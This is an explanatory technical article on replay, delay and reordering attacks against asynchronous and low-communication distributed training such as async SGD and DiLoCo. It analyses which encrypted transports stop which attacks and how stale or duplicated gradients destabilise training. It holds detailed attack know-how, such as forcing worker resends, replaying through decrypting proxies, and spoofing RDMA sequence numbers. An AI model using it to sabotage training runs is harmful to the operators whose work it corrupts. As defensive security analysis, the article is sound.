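# Replay, delay and reordering attacks on asynchronous and low-communication training

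## What are stale updates, and why do training systems accept them?

Distributed training trains one machine-learning model on many machines at once. Each machine or site that does part of the computing is called a worker. A worker processes its share of the data, computes how the model's parameters should change, and sends that change, called an update, to a server, which merges it into the shared model. Large language models need thousands of processors, and some developers now spread a single training run over data centers in different regions. Updates then travel over long, comparatively slow links, and many are stale, meaning they arrive after the shared model has already changed.

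Training systems accept stale updates because waiting for every worker leaves expensive hardware idle. Accepting them creates a security risk. An attacker who cannot read or alter the messages between workers and server may still be able to resend an old one, delay one, or change the order in which they arrive. A system built to merge late updates may merge these too, without raising an error.

### Gradient descent with many workers

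Most training uses some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The model's parameters θ are a long list of numbers, and a loss function measures how badly the model does on the training data. At each step the machine draws a small random batch of examples and computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the parameters a little the other way:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − γ · g(θ(t))

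Here t is the model's version number, g(θ(t)) is the gradient at that version, and γ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The gradient gives the downhill direction at θ(t), which may differ from the downhill direction at other points.

The simplest way to share the work is synchronous training, in which all workers fetch version t, each computes a gradient on its own batch, and the server waits for every gradient before it averages them and takes one step. Mathematically, this is ordinary SGD with a bigger batch, but the slowest worker holds up every step. In *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2016) trained an image classifier on 100 workers and recorded when each gradient arrived. The 98th gradient arrived within two seconds in 80% of steps, but the last one did so in only 30%. The longest wait was 310 seconds.

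Slow workers, or stragglers, remain common on newer hardware. In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied 3,079 language-model training jobs at ByteDance, each on at least 128 GPUs, and simulated how long each job would have taken without stragglers. Stragglers made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower. In the 350 jobs measured in *Straggler Tolerant and Resilient DL Training on Homogeneous GPUs* (2025), stragglers increased latency by about 32% and wasted about 24% of GPU resources.

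The two studies disagree about what causes stragglers. Communication caused them in 83% of the 350 jobs and GPU computation in none. At ByteDance, which has more network capacity than its jobs need, computation was the more common cause, often because the software had divided the work unevenly. The disagreement hardly matters for an attacker, because late updates are so common that one alone is poor evidence of an attack.

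Chen and colleagues kept training synchronous and added spare workers. The server used the first N gradients to arrive for the current version of the model and discarded the rest. They estimated that with 100 machines, training would finish soonest if the server waited for 96 of them. This rule admits no stale gradients, but arrival time determines which workers' gradients are used.

### Asynchronous SGD and staleness

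In asynchronous SGD, each worker fetches the latest parameters, computes a gradient and sends it to the server, which applies it immediately without waiting for the other workers. Chen and colleagues trace this design to a 2012 system by Jeff Dean and others.

Suppose workers A, B and C all fetch version 10 of the model. A finishes first, then B, then C.

| Gradient arrives from | Version it was computed on | Version it is applied to | Staleness τ | New version |
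|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| B | 10 | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| C | 10 | 12 | 2 | 13 |

C's gradient points downhill from version 10, but the server applies it to version 12, so it is two versions late. *Staleness-aware Async-SGD for Distributed Deep Learning* (2015) defines staleness as τ = i − j, where i is the server's current version and j is the version the gradient came from. *Taming Momentum in a Distributed Asynchronous Environment* (2019) counts the updates the server received from other workers while this one was computing, which is also 2 for C. The subtraction is better for studying attacks because it includes the time a message spends on the network, where some attackers operate.

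Staleness is measured in model versions rather than seconds, so an hour-old gradient has τ = 0 if no other worker has sent an update in the meantime. In a busy system, a gradient can fall dozens of versions behind in moments. Chen and colleagues measured an asynchronous run with 40 workers and found that mean staleness ranged from about 14.5 in the top layer to 39 in the bottom layer, with a maximum of 61. The layers differ because a worker reads the bottom layer's parameters first and sends that layer's gradient last. If all 40 workers are equally fast, the mean should be roughly 39, because each of the other 39 sends one update before the first returns. A server that refused every stale gradient in such a run would refuse nearly all of them.

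Lin and colleagues write that asynchronous SGD is not widely adopted for large language models because developers worry about its effect on accuracy. But late updates have returned to large-scale training through methods whose first aim was to send fewer messages.

### DiLoCo and the outer gradient

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, comes from Google DeepMind. A worker in DiLoCo is usually a whole cluster of processors with fast internal connections, and only the links between clusters are slow. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe two nested loops. In the inner loop, each worker copies the shared parameters θ(t−1) and trains alone for H steps, using AdamW, a relative of SGD that adapts the step size for each parameter. Worker i ends up with its own parameters θᵢ(t). It then computes

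Δᵢ(t) = θ(t−1) − θᵢ(t)

This difference is the outer gradient, or pseudo-gradient. Nobody obtains it by differentiating a loss. It is the whole distance the worker's parameters travelled in H steps, with the sign reversed so that subtracting it moves the shared model towards the worker's. In the outer loop the system averages the outer gradients of all workers into Δ(t) and hands the average to a second optimizer:

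θ(t) = OuterOpt(θ(t−1), Δ(t))

If the outer optimizer is plain SGD with a learning rate of 1, the new shared model is the average of the workers' models.

With eight workers that each took 500 training steps between messages (H = 500), DiLoCo communicated 500 times less than conventional training on the same amount of data. It reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for conventional training (lower perplexity means the model predicts text better). Because each message carries the result of hundreds of training steps, losing or repeating one matters more than losing or repeating an ordinary gradient.

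Douillard and colleagues got the best results when the outer optimizer was SGD with Nesterov momentum. Momentum is a running memory m of past updates, which keeps the model moving in directions that recent updates have favored. Liu, Chhaparia and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Local-SGD Training for Language Modeling*, write the rule in a form that amounts to

m_new = β · m_old + Δ

θ_new = θ_old − ε · (β² · m_old + (1 + β) · Δ)

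where ε is the outer learning rate and β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the memory fades. Take β = 0.9. A single outer gradient Δ moves the parameters by 1.9εΔ when it arrives and by a further 0.81εΔ at the next outer step, and each later contribution is a tenth smaller than the one before. The total comes to 10εΔ. Most of an update's influence is thus spread over the steps after its arrival, and the same holds for an update that an attacker has delivered twice.

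The original DiLoCo was synchronous, so it waited for all its workers before updating the shared model. Liu and colleagues instead applied each worker's outer gradient as soon as it was ready, and they identified combining stale outer gradients with momentum as a key difficulty. Two later versions relaxed the timing in other ways.

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the model in fragments at staggered times, compresses each number in the outer gradient to four bits, and lets workers keep training while a fragment is in transit. Because of this overlap, every merge happens a few steps late by design. The delay is safe only within limits. When *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) re-implemented the overlap without the fragments, training diverged.

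Decoupled DiLoCo, described in Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), lets each worker run at its own speed. A central server waits until a minimum number of workers (the quorum) have reported, then merges fragments from whichever workers have reported. DeepMind calls the workers "learners" and the server the "syncer".

The Decoupled DiLoCo paper states that its method, unlike asynchronous SGD, never has to apply a stale gradient from an earlier version of the parameters. This is true in a narrow sense, because the server compares a worker's present parameters with the latest shared copy of the fragment and does not apply a difference that the worker calculated long ago. But a worker that stalls for a while may resume with what the paper calls "slightly stale local state", and one that rejoins after a longer failure may start from state up to H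 steps old (H was 24 in the experiments). The server still merges these workers' parameters, which can come from an old version of the model.

### Why distant data centers use these methods

Conventional data-parallel training exchanges gradients at every step, which requires a lot of bandwidth when the workers are in different places. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), DeepMind's announcement of the method, reports that a run across eight data centers would need 198 Gbit/s with conventional training and 0.84 Gbit/s with Decoupled DiLoCo. Both figures come from a simulation. According to the technical paper, it assumed a model with 5 billion parameters, one second of computing per step, and enough bandwidth to keep the processors computing 95% of the time. Compression accounts for part of the gap. With 16-bit messages instead of 4-bit ones, Decoupled DiLoCo would need 3.3 Gbit/s, still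 about one-sixtieth of the conventional figure.

DeepMind has also done this in practice, training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, a capacity that Douillard describes as relatively achievable with existing connections between data centers. The run was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization over the same network. The paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", since a large project would arrange enough bandwidth in advance. The speedup is best read as applying to projects that have not done so.

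The other reason is hardware failure. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. In DeepMind's simulation of that case, Decoupled DiLoCo with eight workers spent 88% of its time on useful training. Conventional training spent 27%, or 58% if it could continue without the failed machines. A system that stopped for every missing update would do little useful training at this scale, so designers have good reason to let workers drop out and come back late.

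### Replay, delay and reordering

All three attacks use genuine messages. In the earlier example, gradients from workers A, B and C took the model from version 10 to version 13.

In a replay, the attacker records A's message and delivers it again once the server has reached version 13. The server subtracts A's gradient a second time, now with τ = 3, so A's batch of data counts twice. The attacker doesn't need to understand the message. Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Security Considerations Guidelines*, a guide for designers of internet protocols, give the example of an encrypted stock order. Someone who captures the order and sends it again may cause a second trade without reading it.

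In a delay attack, the attacker holds back A's message. B's gradient is then applied to version 10 and C's to version 11, so both are fresher than they would have been without the delay. If other updates bring the model to version 15 before the attacker releases A's message, A's gradient has a staleness of 5 instead of 0. In a system with rounds or deadlines, A's update may miss its round and have no effect. Holding a message forever has the same effect as deleting it.

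Reordering means delivering the messages as C, B, A. With plain SGD and a constant learning rate, version 13 is the same in either order, because it is version 10 minus the same three steps. Later training differs because C's gradient now arrives first, so C rather than A fetches version 11 and computes its next gradient there. If the server gives stale updates less weight, C's gradient counts in full and A's counts least. Order also matters with momentum, because the gradient that arrives first carries over into more of the later steps.

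An attacker can interfere with messages from the server to the workers in the same way. If the attacker delays the new parameters sent to C, C keeps training from an old version, and its next update is already stale when C sends it.

### Who could carry out such attacks

An on-path attacker controls a link or device that the messages pass through, such as a router between two data centers, but does not hold the encryption keys. The IETF, which writes internet standards, has a draft threat model for QUIC, an encrypted internet transport protocol. According to that draft, *Add initial threat model to security considerations*, an on-path attacker can delay, reorder and drop packets, but cannot modify the part that encryption and authentication protect. The attacker could probably also tell when updates are passing without reading them. Streaming DiLoCo's communication schedule is fixed before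 training starts, and large transfers at regular intervals are easy to spot.

A compromised worker is a much stronger attacker because it holds valid keys. It can re-sign an old gradient as new, or label a gradient from model version 10 as one from version 12. Rescorla and Korver note that internet protocols generally assume neither machine in an exchange has been compromised, and that protecting against an attack when one has been is "extraordinarily difficult".

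Whoever schedules the machines, such as a cloud provider, a cluster administrator, or an intruder in the job-scheduling software, can make an update stale without touching any messages. They only need to pause worker C after it fetches the model and before it sends its gradient. C still computes the gradient honestly and signs it correctly, and the message crosses the network without delay. The only sign that it is late is the model version C used to compute it.

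Research on distributed training often groups faulty and malicious machines together as Byzantine workers, which may behave in any way, from sending random numbers to sending updates designed to do damage. A compromised worker is Byzantine, but a worker that an on-path attacker or a scheduler slows down is still honest, even though the two can look alike to the server.

A digital signature does not show when an update was produced. To sign an update, a worker uses its private key to compute a short code from the exact bytes of the message. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key produced those bytes, but a copy of the message sent a week later passes the same check. Writing the time into the message is not enough by itself. The US standards agency NIST (2009) warned that a signed message with a stated signing time gives no assurance of that time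 unless the time itself can be trusted. NIST (2025) has since proposed withdrawing this guidance, saying that newer time-stamping standards cover the subject more fully.

One remedy in the 2009 guidance is for the verifier to supply data that the signer must include in the signed message. A training server could send each worker a new random number and accept only updates signed together with it. The server would then reject a recording of an old update. This would not stop a compromised worker from signing an old gradient with the new number, or an attacker from delaying an honest worker's signed update for an hour.

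## Which of these attacks do encrypted connections already stop?

Encrypted connections stop most attempts to replay or reorder the pieces of an update in transit. They do little against delay, and nothing to stop a worker from sending the same update twice. The protocols number packets, or pieces of a byte stream, separately for each connection, and these numbers don't identify model versions.

These protocols also assign sequence numbers to pieces of data far smaller than an update. For a model with 5 billion parameters, an outer gradient at four bits per parameter is 2.5 GB, which TLS, the most common protocol, would split into about 150,000 records.

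### How TLS 1.3 numbers its records

TLS protects most web traffic. It runs on top of TCP, which resends lost packets and delivers bytes in order. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) sets out the current standard, which is designed to be secure even when an attacker completely controls the network.

A connection begins with a handshake, in which the two ends agree on new secret keys. The sender then cuts its data into records of at most 16,384 bytes. It encrypts each one with a method that also authenticates it, so decryption fails if anyone has changed the record. Besides the key and the data, the encryption needs a nonce, a number that must be different for every record:

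nonce = IV XOR n

Here IV is a secret value that stays fixed until the keys change, n is the record's sequence number, and XOR combines the two bit by bit. Each end tracks n with its own 64-bit counter for each direction, which starts at zero and goes up by one after every record, so the sender never transmits n.

Suppose the server has processed records 0 to 8 and an attacker delivers record 5 again. The server tries to decrypt it with the nonce for record 9, but the worker encrypted it with the nonce for record 5. Decryption fails, and the standard requires the server to close the connection. The same happens if record 9 goes missing and record 10 arrives in its place. Records replayed from an earlier connection also fail to decrypt, because every full handshake produces different keys.

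Swapping or copying network packets does not change what TLS receives, because TCP sorts packets and discards duplicates first. To get an old record to TLS, an attacker must forge TCP's sequence numbers, which TLS does not protect. Doing so breaks the connection but does not deliver a second copy of the update.

With AES-GCM, a widely used cipher, the sender must change keys or close the connection before sending about 24 million full records. That is roughly 390 GB, or 155 of the 2.5 GB updates. The record count then restarts at zero, but an attacker can't replay the old record 0 because the key has changed.

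A broken connection can leave the server with only part of an update. TLS therefore marks the end of the data with an encrypted closing message. If the TCP connection closes before that message arrives, the update may be incomplete, so the server should check that it has the whole update before merging it.

### The IPsec window

IPsec encrypts individual network packets, often between gateways at the edges of two sites. Packets can get lost or overtake one another on the way, so a receiver that gave up at the first gap would be useless. Kent (2005), in *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)*, specifies a looser check for ESP, the part of IPsec that does the encrypting. Each packet carries a sequence number, and the receiver keeps a sliding window of recent numbers. If T is the highest number it has authenticated and W is the size of the window, the lowest number it will accept is

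B = T − W + 1

Take the default window of 64 packets, with T = 1000. The window runs from 937 to 1000. Suppose the receiver already has every packet in it except 960, and the following packets arrive in this order:

| Packet | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 960 | Accept | Inside the window and not yet received |
| 960 again | Reject | Already received |
| 936 | Reject | Below the window, even if it never arrived before |
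| 1001 | Accept | New highest number; the window moves to 938–1001 |
| 1100 | Accept | New highest number; the window moves to 1037–1100 |
| 1010 | Reject | Genuine and never received, but now below the window |

The receiver moves the window only after a packet passes its integrity check, so an attacker cannot push it forward with a made-up number.

At 2 Gbit/s, the lower end of the links in DeepMind's four-region run, a 64-packet window of 1,500-byte packets passes in about 0.4 milliseconds. If an attacker holds one packet for longer than that while the rest flow past, the receiver will discard it. TCP then resends the data in a new packet with a new number, so the attack causes only a short delay. Kent recommends larger windows for faster links but gives no sizes.

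The window measures distance in packets, not time. If the attacker holds back every packet from some point on, T stops rising, and the receiver will accept the whole batch an hour later as long as the keys are still valid.

The receiver can also choose whether to use ESP's replay protection. It is unavailable when several senders share one set of keys, and Kent advises against offering it when people distribute the keys by hand. An operator who linked a dozen workers with one hand-copied key would have encryption but no replay protection.

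### DTLS and MACsec

DTLS adapts TLS to networks that may lose or reorder packets. *The Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, Tschofenig and Modadugu) describes its guarantees as equivalent to those of TLS 1.3 except for order protection and non-replayability. DTLS can check for replays with a window like that of IPsec, but an application may switch the check off. DTLS 1.3 is also not yet widely available, which is why *New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3* (Salz and Aviram, 2026) exempts DTLS from its requirement.

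MACsec encrypts Ethernet frames on a local network, for example between two switches. Its replay window is weaker than ESP's. Seaman (2014), in *Preemption and MACsec replay protection*, explains that with a window of zero, the receiver accepts a frame only if its number is higher than that of every frame it has already validated. With a larger window, it accepts frames inside the window "even if repeated". The receiver in the ESP example rejected the second copy of packet 960, but a MACsec receiver with a 64-frame window would accept repeated copies until the window had moved past it. Intel's *Anti-Replay Protection*, which documents one hardware implementation, describes the test as a comparison with the lowest acceptable number, with no record of which frames have already arrived.

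MACsec's replay protection depends on how the switch is configured. On Extreme Networks switches, the replay window defaults to zero, according to the company's *Enabling MACsec Replay Protection*. If the operator turns replay protection off, the switch counts late frames but still forwards them.

Some networks reorder frames in normal use, so operators have a reason to widen the window. In another note, Seaman puts the practical maximum window on a 100 Gbit/s link at about 2^27 (134 million) frames. That is just over a second of the smallest possible frames at full load, and Seaman calls even this a significant overestimate. An attacker could repeat any frame in such a window. The note also describes how MACsec's key agreement protocol can limit delay directly, by letting the sender periodically send the receiver the lowest packet number it should still accept. TLS and ESP have nothing comparable,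 but the limit covers only the stretch of network between two MACsec devices.

Repeating a frame is not enough on its own to repeat an update. If the frame carries TCP traffic, TCP discards the duplicate. The risk is greater for traffic that does not use TCP, which includes much of the traffic between GPU servers.

### Why RDMA packet numbers are not a security measure

GPU servers often exchange data by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's operating system. The sequence numbers in RDMA packets can be mistaken for replay protection. A slide in a presentation on RDMA attacks by Taranov, a researcher at ETH Zurich, shows that the receiving card checks the connection's number, the packet sequence number and two checksums, and labels these checks "No security here".

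Neither the sequence number nor the checksums use a secret key. The sequence number lets the network card detect accidental loss, and it is sent unencrypted. An on-path attacker can read the current number, write the next one on an old packet, and recompute the checksums.

The number is also only 24 bits, so it starts again after 16.8 million packets. One connection filling a 400 Gbit/s link with 4,096-byte packets sends that many in about 1.4 seconds. A recorded packet's number then becomes valid again, and the attacker can replay the packet unchanged. TLS and ESP avoid this by requiring new keys before a number can repeat.

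*ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) showed that attackers could inject packets by impersonating a machine, gain unauthorized access to memory, and deny service. Taranov later summarized the study as 10 vulnerabilities and 6 implemented attacks. *NeVerMore* (2022) showed that a user without special privileges can bypass the operating system's protections and inject packets into any RDMA connection on the local network controller. Such an attacker needs an account on a worker's machine rather than a position on the network path. Replay then matters little, because an attacker who can inject packets can send the server a forged update.

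The packet number provides real protection only when it is used with a key. Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues proposed sRDMA, in which the network card encrypts and authenticates packets. Taranov writes that both ends extend the 24-bit packet number to a 64-bit counter but send only the last 24 bits, and that the counter supplies the nonce, much as in TLS. Operators can also run RDMA through IPsec if they use RoCEv2, a version of RDMA carried in ordinary internet packets.

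Training programs usually leave the choice of transport to a communication library such as NCCL or Gloo. These libraries can run over ordinary TCP connections or over RDMA, so knowing which library a program uses is not enough to tell whether its updates have any of the protections above. The operator has to check which transport the library uses and what, if anything, encrypts it.

### What still gets through

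TLS does not prevent delay attacks, because it guarantees the order of records but sets no deadline for their arrival. An attacker can hold all of a worker's packets for ten minutes, and every record will still decrypt correctly on release if neither end has timed out. The attacker may not need to control a link. *LoRDMA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) describes a low-rate denial-of-service attack that exploits the mechanisms RDMA networks use to control traffic. Encrypting the updates would not remove that weakness, because the attack targets the network's flow control rather than the contents of packets.

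Delay also lets an attacker reorder updates from different workers. TLS counts records separately on each worker's connection to the server, so it does not detect reordering across connections. It also keeps a separate count for each direction of a connection, so it does not detect a delay that affects only the parameters sent to a worker.

An attacker who cannot replay an update may be able to make the worker resend it. Worker A sends its update, and the server receives and merges it. The attacker blocks the server's confirmation and breaks the connection, which takes only one junk record. A's software cannot determine whether the update arrived, so it reconnects and sends the update again. The new connection has new keys and numbers its records from zero, and every record on it is genuine. Unless the training software detects that the update is a repeat, the server merges it twice.

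The attacker can repeat this only as many times as the worker retries. Rescorla notes that any application whose clients retry already needs its own defense against duplicates that arrive on different TLS connections. In training, this means the training software has to label each update.

When a worker reconnects to a server it has used before, TLS 1.3 can let it send data in its first message, before the handshake finishes. The worker encrypts this early data with a key derived from a secret the two already share. The server contributes nothing new to that key, so an attacker can copy the message and deliver it again on another connection.

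Servers can limit the damage by remembering recent first messages and refusing repeats. The standard's minimum is that each server instance accepts a given message at most once, so eight instances that do not share records could accept it eight times. Checking the message's age is not enough by itself. Rescorla suggests a tolerance of around ten seconds on the internet and warns that billions of replays could fit into that time. Training systems can leave early data off, which is the required default. Doing so adds one round trip, usually a fraction of a second, while sending 2.5 GB at 2 Gbit/s takes ten seconds.

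Some networks place a proxy or load balancer between worker and server that decrypts the traffic and encrypts it again. This creates two TLS connections with separate keys and sequence numbers, and Rescorla states that the security analysis covers each connection only separately. Whoever controls the intermediary can store an update and send it twice, with a correct sequence number each time. A worker's signature would not expose the second copy. IPsec gateways create a similar gap, because packets travel from the gateway to the server without IPsec protection.

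TLS does not stop a compromised worker from replaying an old gradient, because the worker can put it into a new record, which TLS will number and encrypt like any other data. Stolen keys are nearly as useful to an attacker. An attacker who learns a connection's current traffic secret can compute all later ones on that connection, so routine key changes do not shut the attacker out. Only a new handshake with a new key exchange does, and even that fails if the attacker has the worker's long-term private key, because the attacker can then open a connection in the worker's name.

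The table shows which attacks each protection stops when the operator has turned on ESP's replay check and set the MACsec window to zero.

| Attack | TLS 1.3 | IPsec ESP | MACsec | RDMA without encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying a packet or record on the same connection | Yes; the connection closes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Replaying it after a change of keys | Yes, except early data | Yes | Yes | No keys to change |
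| Reordering within one connection | Yes; the connection closes | Only beyond the window | Yes | No |
| Reordering updates from different workers | No | No | No | No |
| Delaying all traffic on a connection | No | No | Only between two MACsec devices, if the sender sets a limit | No |
| Making a worker resend its update | No | No | No | No |
| Replaying through an intermediary that decrypts | No | No | No | No |
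| Sending an old update from a compromised worker | No | No | No | No |

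## How much can late, repeated or reordered gradients harm asynchronous SGD?

In SGD without momentum, the harm from late gradients depends mostly on the step size. They slow training somewhat when steps are small and can make it diverge when steps are large. A repeated gradient moves the model again each time it arrives, and an attacker who keeps repeating it can keep the model away from the optimum. Reordering gradients usually does very little harm.

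Most of the evidence on this question is mathematical. The experiments below imposed fixed or random delays, so they measure the effect of staleness but not what a determined attacker could achieve.

### When late gradients make training diverge

Take a model with a single parameter, and let x be its distance from the best value. Let the loss be cx²/2, where the curvature c measures how steeply the loss bends. The gradient is then cx. If every gradient arrives τ versions late, SGD follows the rule

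x(t+1) = x(t) − α · x(t−τ)

where α is the learning rate times the curvature. Suppose α = 1 and the model has been sitting at x = 1. Without delay, x reaches 0 in one step and stays there. With τ = 1 it runs through 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 and repeats that cycle forever. With τ = 2 it goes 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3, 4, 3, 0, −4, −7, and the swings keep growing. The late gradients still push x downwards after it has passed zero, so it overshoots further each time.

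Giladi, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2019), in *At Stability's Edge*, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PipeMare*, worked out exactly where this starts. Trying a solution of the form x(t) = zᵗ turns the rule into the equation z^(τ+1) − z^τ + α = 0. The swings die out only if every solution z has an absolute value below 1, which for positive α means

α < 2 · sin(π / (2(2τ+1)))

| Staleness τ | Training is stable for α below |
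|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.15 |
| 39 | 0.04 |

A step size that works well at one delay can therefore fail at a slightly longer one. For example, a run tuned at τ = 4 might use α = 0.3, just inside the limit. At τ = 5 the limit is 0.28, and the same run diverges. In a real model, curvature varies by direction, and the direction with the highest curvature sets the limit.

Giladi and colleagues tested the prediction with a setup that resembles a delay attack starting mid-run. They trained an image classifier without delay for 10,000 epochs (passes through the data), until it had settled, then delayed its gradients. At some combinations of delay and learning rate, the model left the solution it had found. The highest safe learning rate fell in inverse proportion to the delay, as predicted. Under their rule, an operator who wants to keep the same solutions stable at τ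 = 32 as at τ = 0 must cut the learning rate to about one forty-first of its original value.

Below the limit, late gradients mostly slow training. *Toward Understanding the Impact of Staleness in Distributed Machine Learning* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) simulated random delays of up to 16 steps. On a small image classifier, plain SGD needed less than twice as many batches to reach the target accuracy as without delay. With Adam, a close relative of the AdamW that DiLoCo uses, some networks needed up to six times as many. Delay slowed deeper networks more than shallow ones.

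Delay does the least harm when the gradient barely changes from one step to the next, because an old gradient is then almost as good as a new one. *Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation* (2026) proves that a delayed run stays close to the undelayed one when successive steps are nearly the same and noise is small.

### How much delay an attacker can add

In the quadratic example, every gradient is equally late. An attacker cannot always cause this by holding messages, because if it holds all of them, the model stops changing and the gradients do not become more stale.

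In ordinary asynchronous SGD, each worker waits for new parameters before it starts another gradient. Every time the server applies one worker's gradient, the other workers' unfinished gradients become one version older. With K workers, total staleness therefore grows by K − 1 per update, regardless of arrival order. *Ordered Local Momentum for Asynchronous Distributed Learning under Arbitrary Delays* (2026) uses this count to show that at least half of the applied gradients have a delay below 2K. *Faster Stochastic Optimization with Arbitrary Delays via Asynchronous Mini-Batching* (Attia, Gaash and Koren, 2024) proves that average staleness cannot exceed K − 1.

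In the 40-worker run that Chen and colleagues measured, mean staleness in the bottom layer was already 39, the highest possible average, so an attacker could only make some gradients staler and others fresher. An attacker could do more harm where a few fast workers supply most of the updates. Average staleness is then low, and the operator may have chosen a large step size to suit it. The attacker can raise that average by slowing the fast workers.

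Making some gradients staler and others fresher can still harm training. *The Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Asynchronous Shared Memory* (Alistarh, De Sa and Konstantinov, 2018) analyzes an adversary that controls when each thread of a program runs. Its example uses the same quadratic loss and two workers, and it works equally well if the adversary delays messages instead of scheduling threads.

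Let α = 0.1, and let both workers compute a gradient at x = 1. The attacker holds back one worker's gradient while the other worker completes 100 updates, which bring x down to 0.00003. The attacker then releases the old gradient, which is still as large as it was at x = 1, and applying it moves x to about −0.1. An undisturbed run would get that close to zero in 22 updates, so the attack has wasted nearly 80 of the 100 updates.

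Holding the gradient for 1,000 updates would waste nearly 980 of them. Alistarh and colleagues prove that with a fixed step size, this kind of attack can slow training in proportion to the delay. The attacker doesn't need to read any gradient or know anything about the model. Training still progresses in this example, because each round leaves x ten times closer to zero than the round before. A smaller step size α weakens the attack, because the old gradient can move x only by α times that gradient.

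Several old gradients arriving together do more harm. Attia and colleagues construct a case in which many workers compute gradients at the same starting point and the server applies all of them before any fresh one. With eleven workers and α = 0.6, the burst takes x from 1 to −5.6. Fresh gradients from one worker then take two updates to bring x back within its original distance from zero. With α = 0.1, the same burst takes x to −0.1, which is closer to zero than it started.

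### What a repeated gradient does

If a server applies a gradient g to the model k times with learning rate γ, it moves the parameters by −kγg, so the mini-batch that produced g counts k times. If one gradient in a run of 1,000 arrives ten times, it makes up about 1% of all the updates instead of 0.1%.

If k copies of a gradient arrive at once, they act like a single step k times as long. On the quadratic with α = 0.5, one fresh gradient moves x from 1 to 0.5. Five copies of that gradient move x from 1 to −1.5, which is further from zero than where it started.

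Spreading the copies out over time can be worse. When a worker trains on the same batch again, it computes a new gradient, which shrinks as the model learns that batch. A recorded gradient never shrinks. Suppose an attacker records the gradient from x = 1 and replays it after every genuine update:

x(t+1) = x(t) − αx(t) − α

The two pushes balance at x = −1, so the model settles as far from the best value as it started, but on the other side. A smaller α slows the drift but does not change where the model settles. With one replay for every ten genuine updates and α = 0.1, x stays between about −0.05 and −0.15.

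The limit on average staleness doesn't protect against replayed gradients. Delaying a gradient keeps its worker waiting, but replaying one doesn't tie up a worker, so an attacker can send gradients of any age as often as the server accepts them. On encrypted connections, replaying gradients usually requires a compromised worker or an intermediary that decrypts the traffic.

### Why reordering alone is often weak

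With a constant learning rate, swapping two gradients that workers have already computed changes only the model version between the two updates. The first worker to report uses that version to compute its next gradient.

A two-worker example shows the size of that effect. Suppose worker A's data fit x = 1 best and worker B's fit x = −1, so their gradients are x − 1 and x + 1. Both workers start from x = 0 and use step size γ. After one gradient from each, x is back at 0 in either order. But if A's gradient arrived first, A computes its next gradient at x = γ, while B computes its next one at x = 0. After both of these gradients are applied, x is −γ². If B's gradient arrived first, x is +γ².

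The swap changes the result by 2γ². With γ = 0.01 that is 0.0002, a fiftieth of the distance a single gradient moved the model at the start. Repeating the swap gains the attacker little, because if A's gradient arrives first in every round, x ends up alternating between roughly +γ/2 and −γ/2.

Reordering matters more when the server treats early and late arrivals differently. If a scheduled tenfold cut in the learning rate falls between the two arrivals, x ends at +0.9γ when A's gradient comes first and at −0.9γ when B's comes first. With γ = 0.01, the gap is 0.018, 90 times larger than before. Scheduled cuts are rare, but a server that shrinks the step for stale gradients changes its step size often.

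Momentum also makes the order of gradients matter. With ordinary rather than Nesterov momentum and β = 0.9, after two updates the first gradient to arrive has moved the model by 1.9 times its own step, while the second has moved it by only 1 times its own step. These multiples eventually become equal, but by then workers have computed new gradients from the models in between.

Reordering is therefore usually a weak attack when it moves a gradient past only one or two others, but moving a gradient past a thousand others is a delay attack.

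### What the convergence bounds promise

Researchers have proved limits on how much delay can slow asynchronous SGD. For neural networks, they have shown only that training reaches a model where the gradient is small, so further training would change little. This may not be the best possible model. The proofs also assume that the loss is smooth, meaning that a small change in the parameters cannot change the gradient much.

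If σ² is the variance of the gradients' noise and ε is the target for the squared size of the gradient, the number of updates needed grows roughly as

σ²/ε² + D/ε

Only D depends on delay. The first term grows faster as the target gets stricter, so moderate delays may barely slow a long, noisy run.

The results replace D with different quantities. The table is for a run with 40 workers, an average delay of 40 and a maximum delay of 4,000, and it leaves out constant factors.

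| Result | Step size | D | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier bound by Stich and Karimireddy | Constant | Longest delay | 4,000 |
| Koloskova and colleagues | Constant | √(average × longest delay) | 400 |
| Koloskova and colleagues | Smaller for very late gradients | Average delay | 40 |
| Mishchenko and colleagues | Smaller for late gradients | Number of workers | 40 |

In *Sharper Convergence Guarantees for Asynchronous SGD for Distributed and Federated Learning*, Koloskova, Stich and Jaggi got from the second row to the third by having the server either shrink the step for gradients whose delay is more than twice the number of active workers or drop those gradients. Dropping them wastes at most about half the work, because fewer than half of all gradients can be more than twice as late as the average.

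*Asynchronous SGD Beats Minibatch SGD Under Arbitrary Delays* (Mishchenko, Bach and colleagues, 2022) explains why one very late gradient need not matter. Suppose one worker takes a microsecond per gradient and another takes a second. The slow worker's gradients are a million versions late, but 99.9999% of the updates have no delay.

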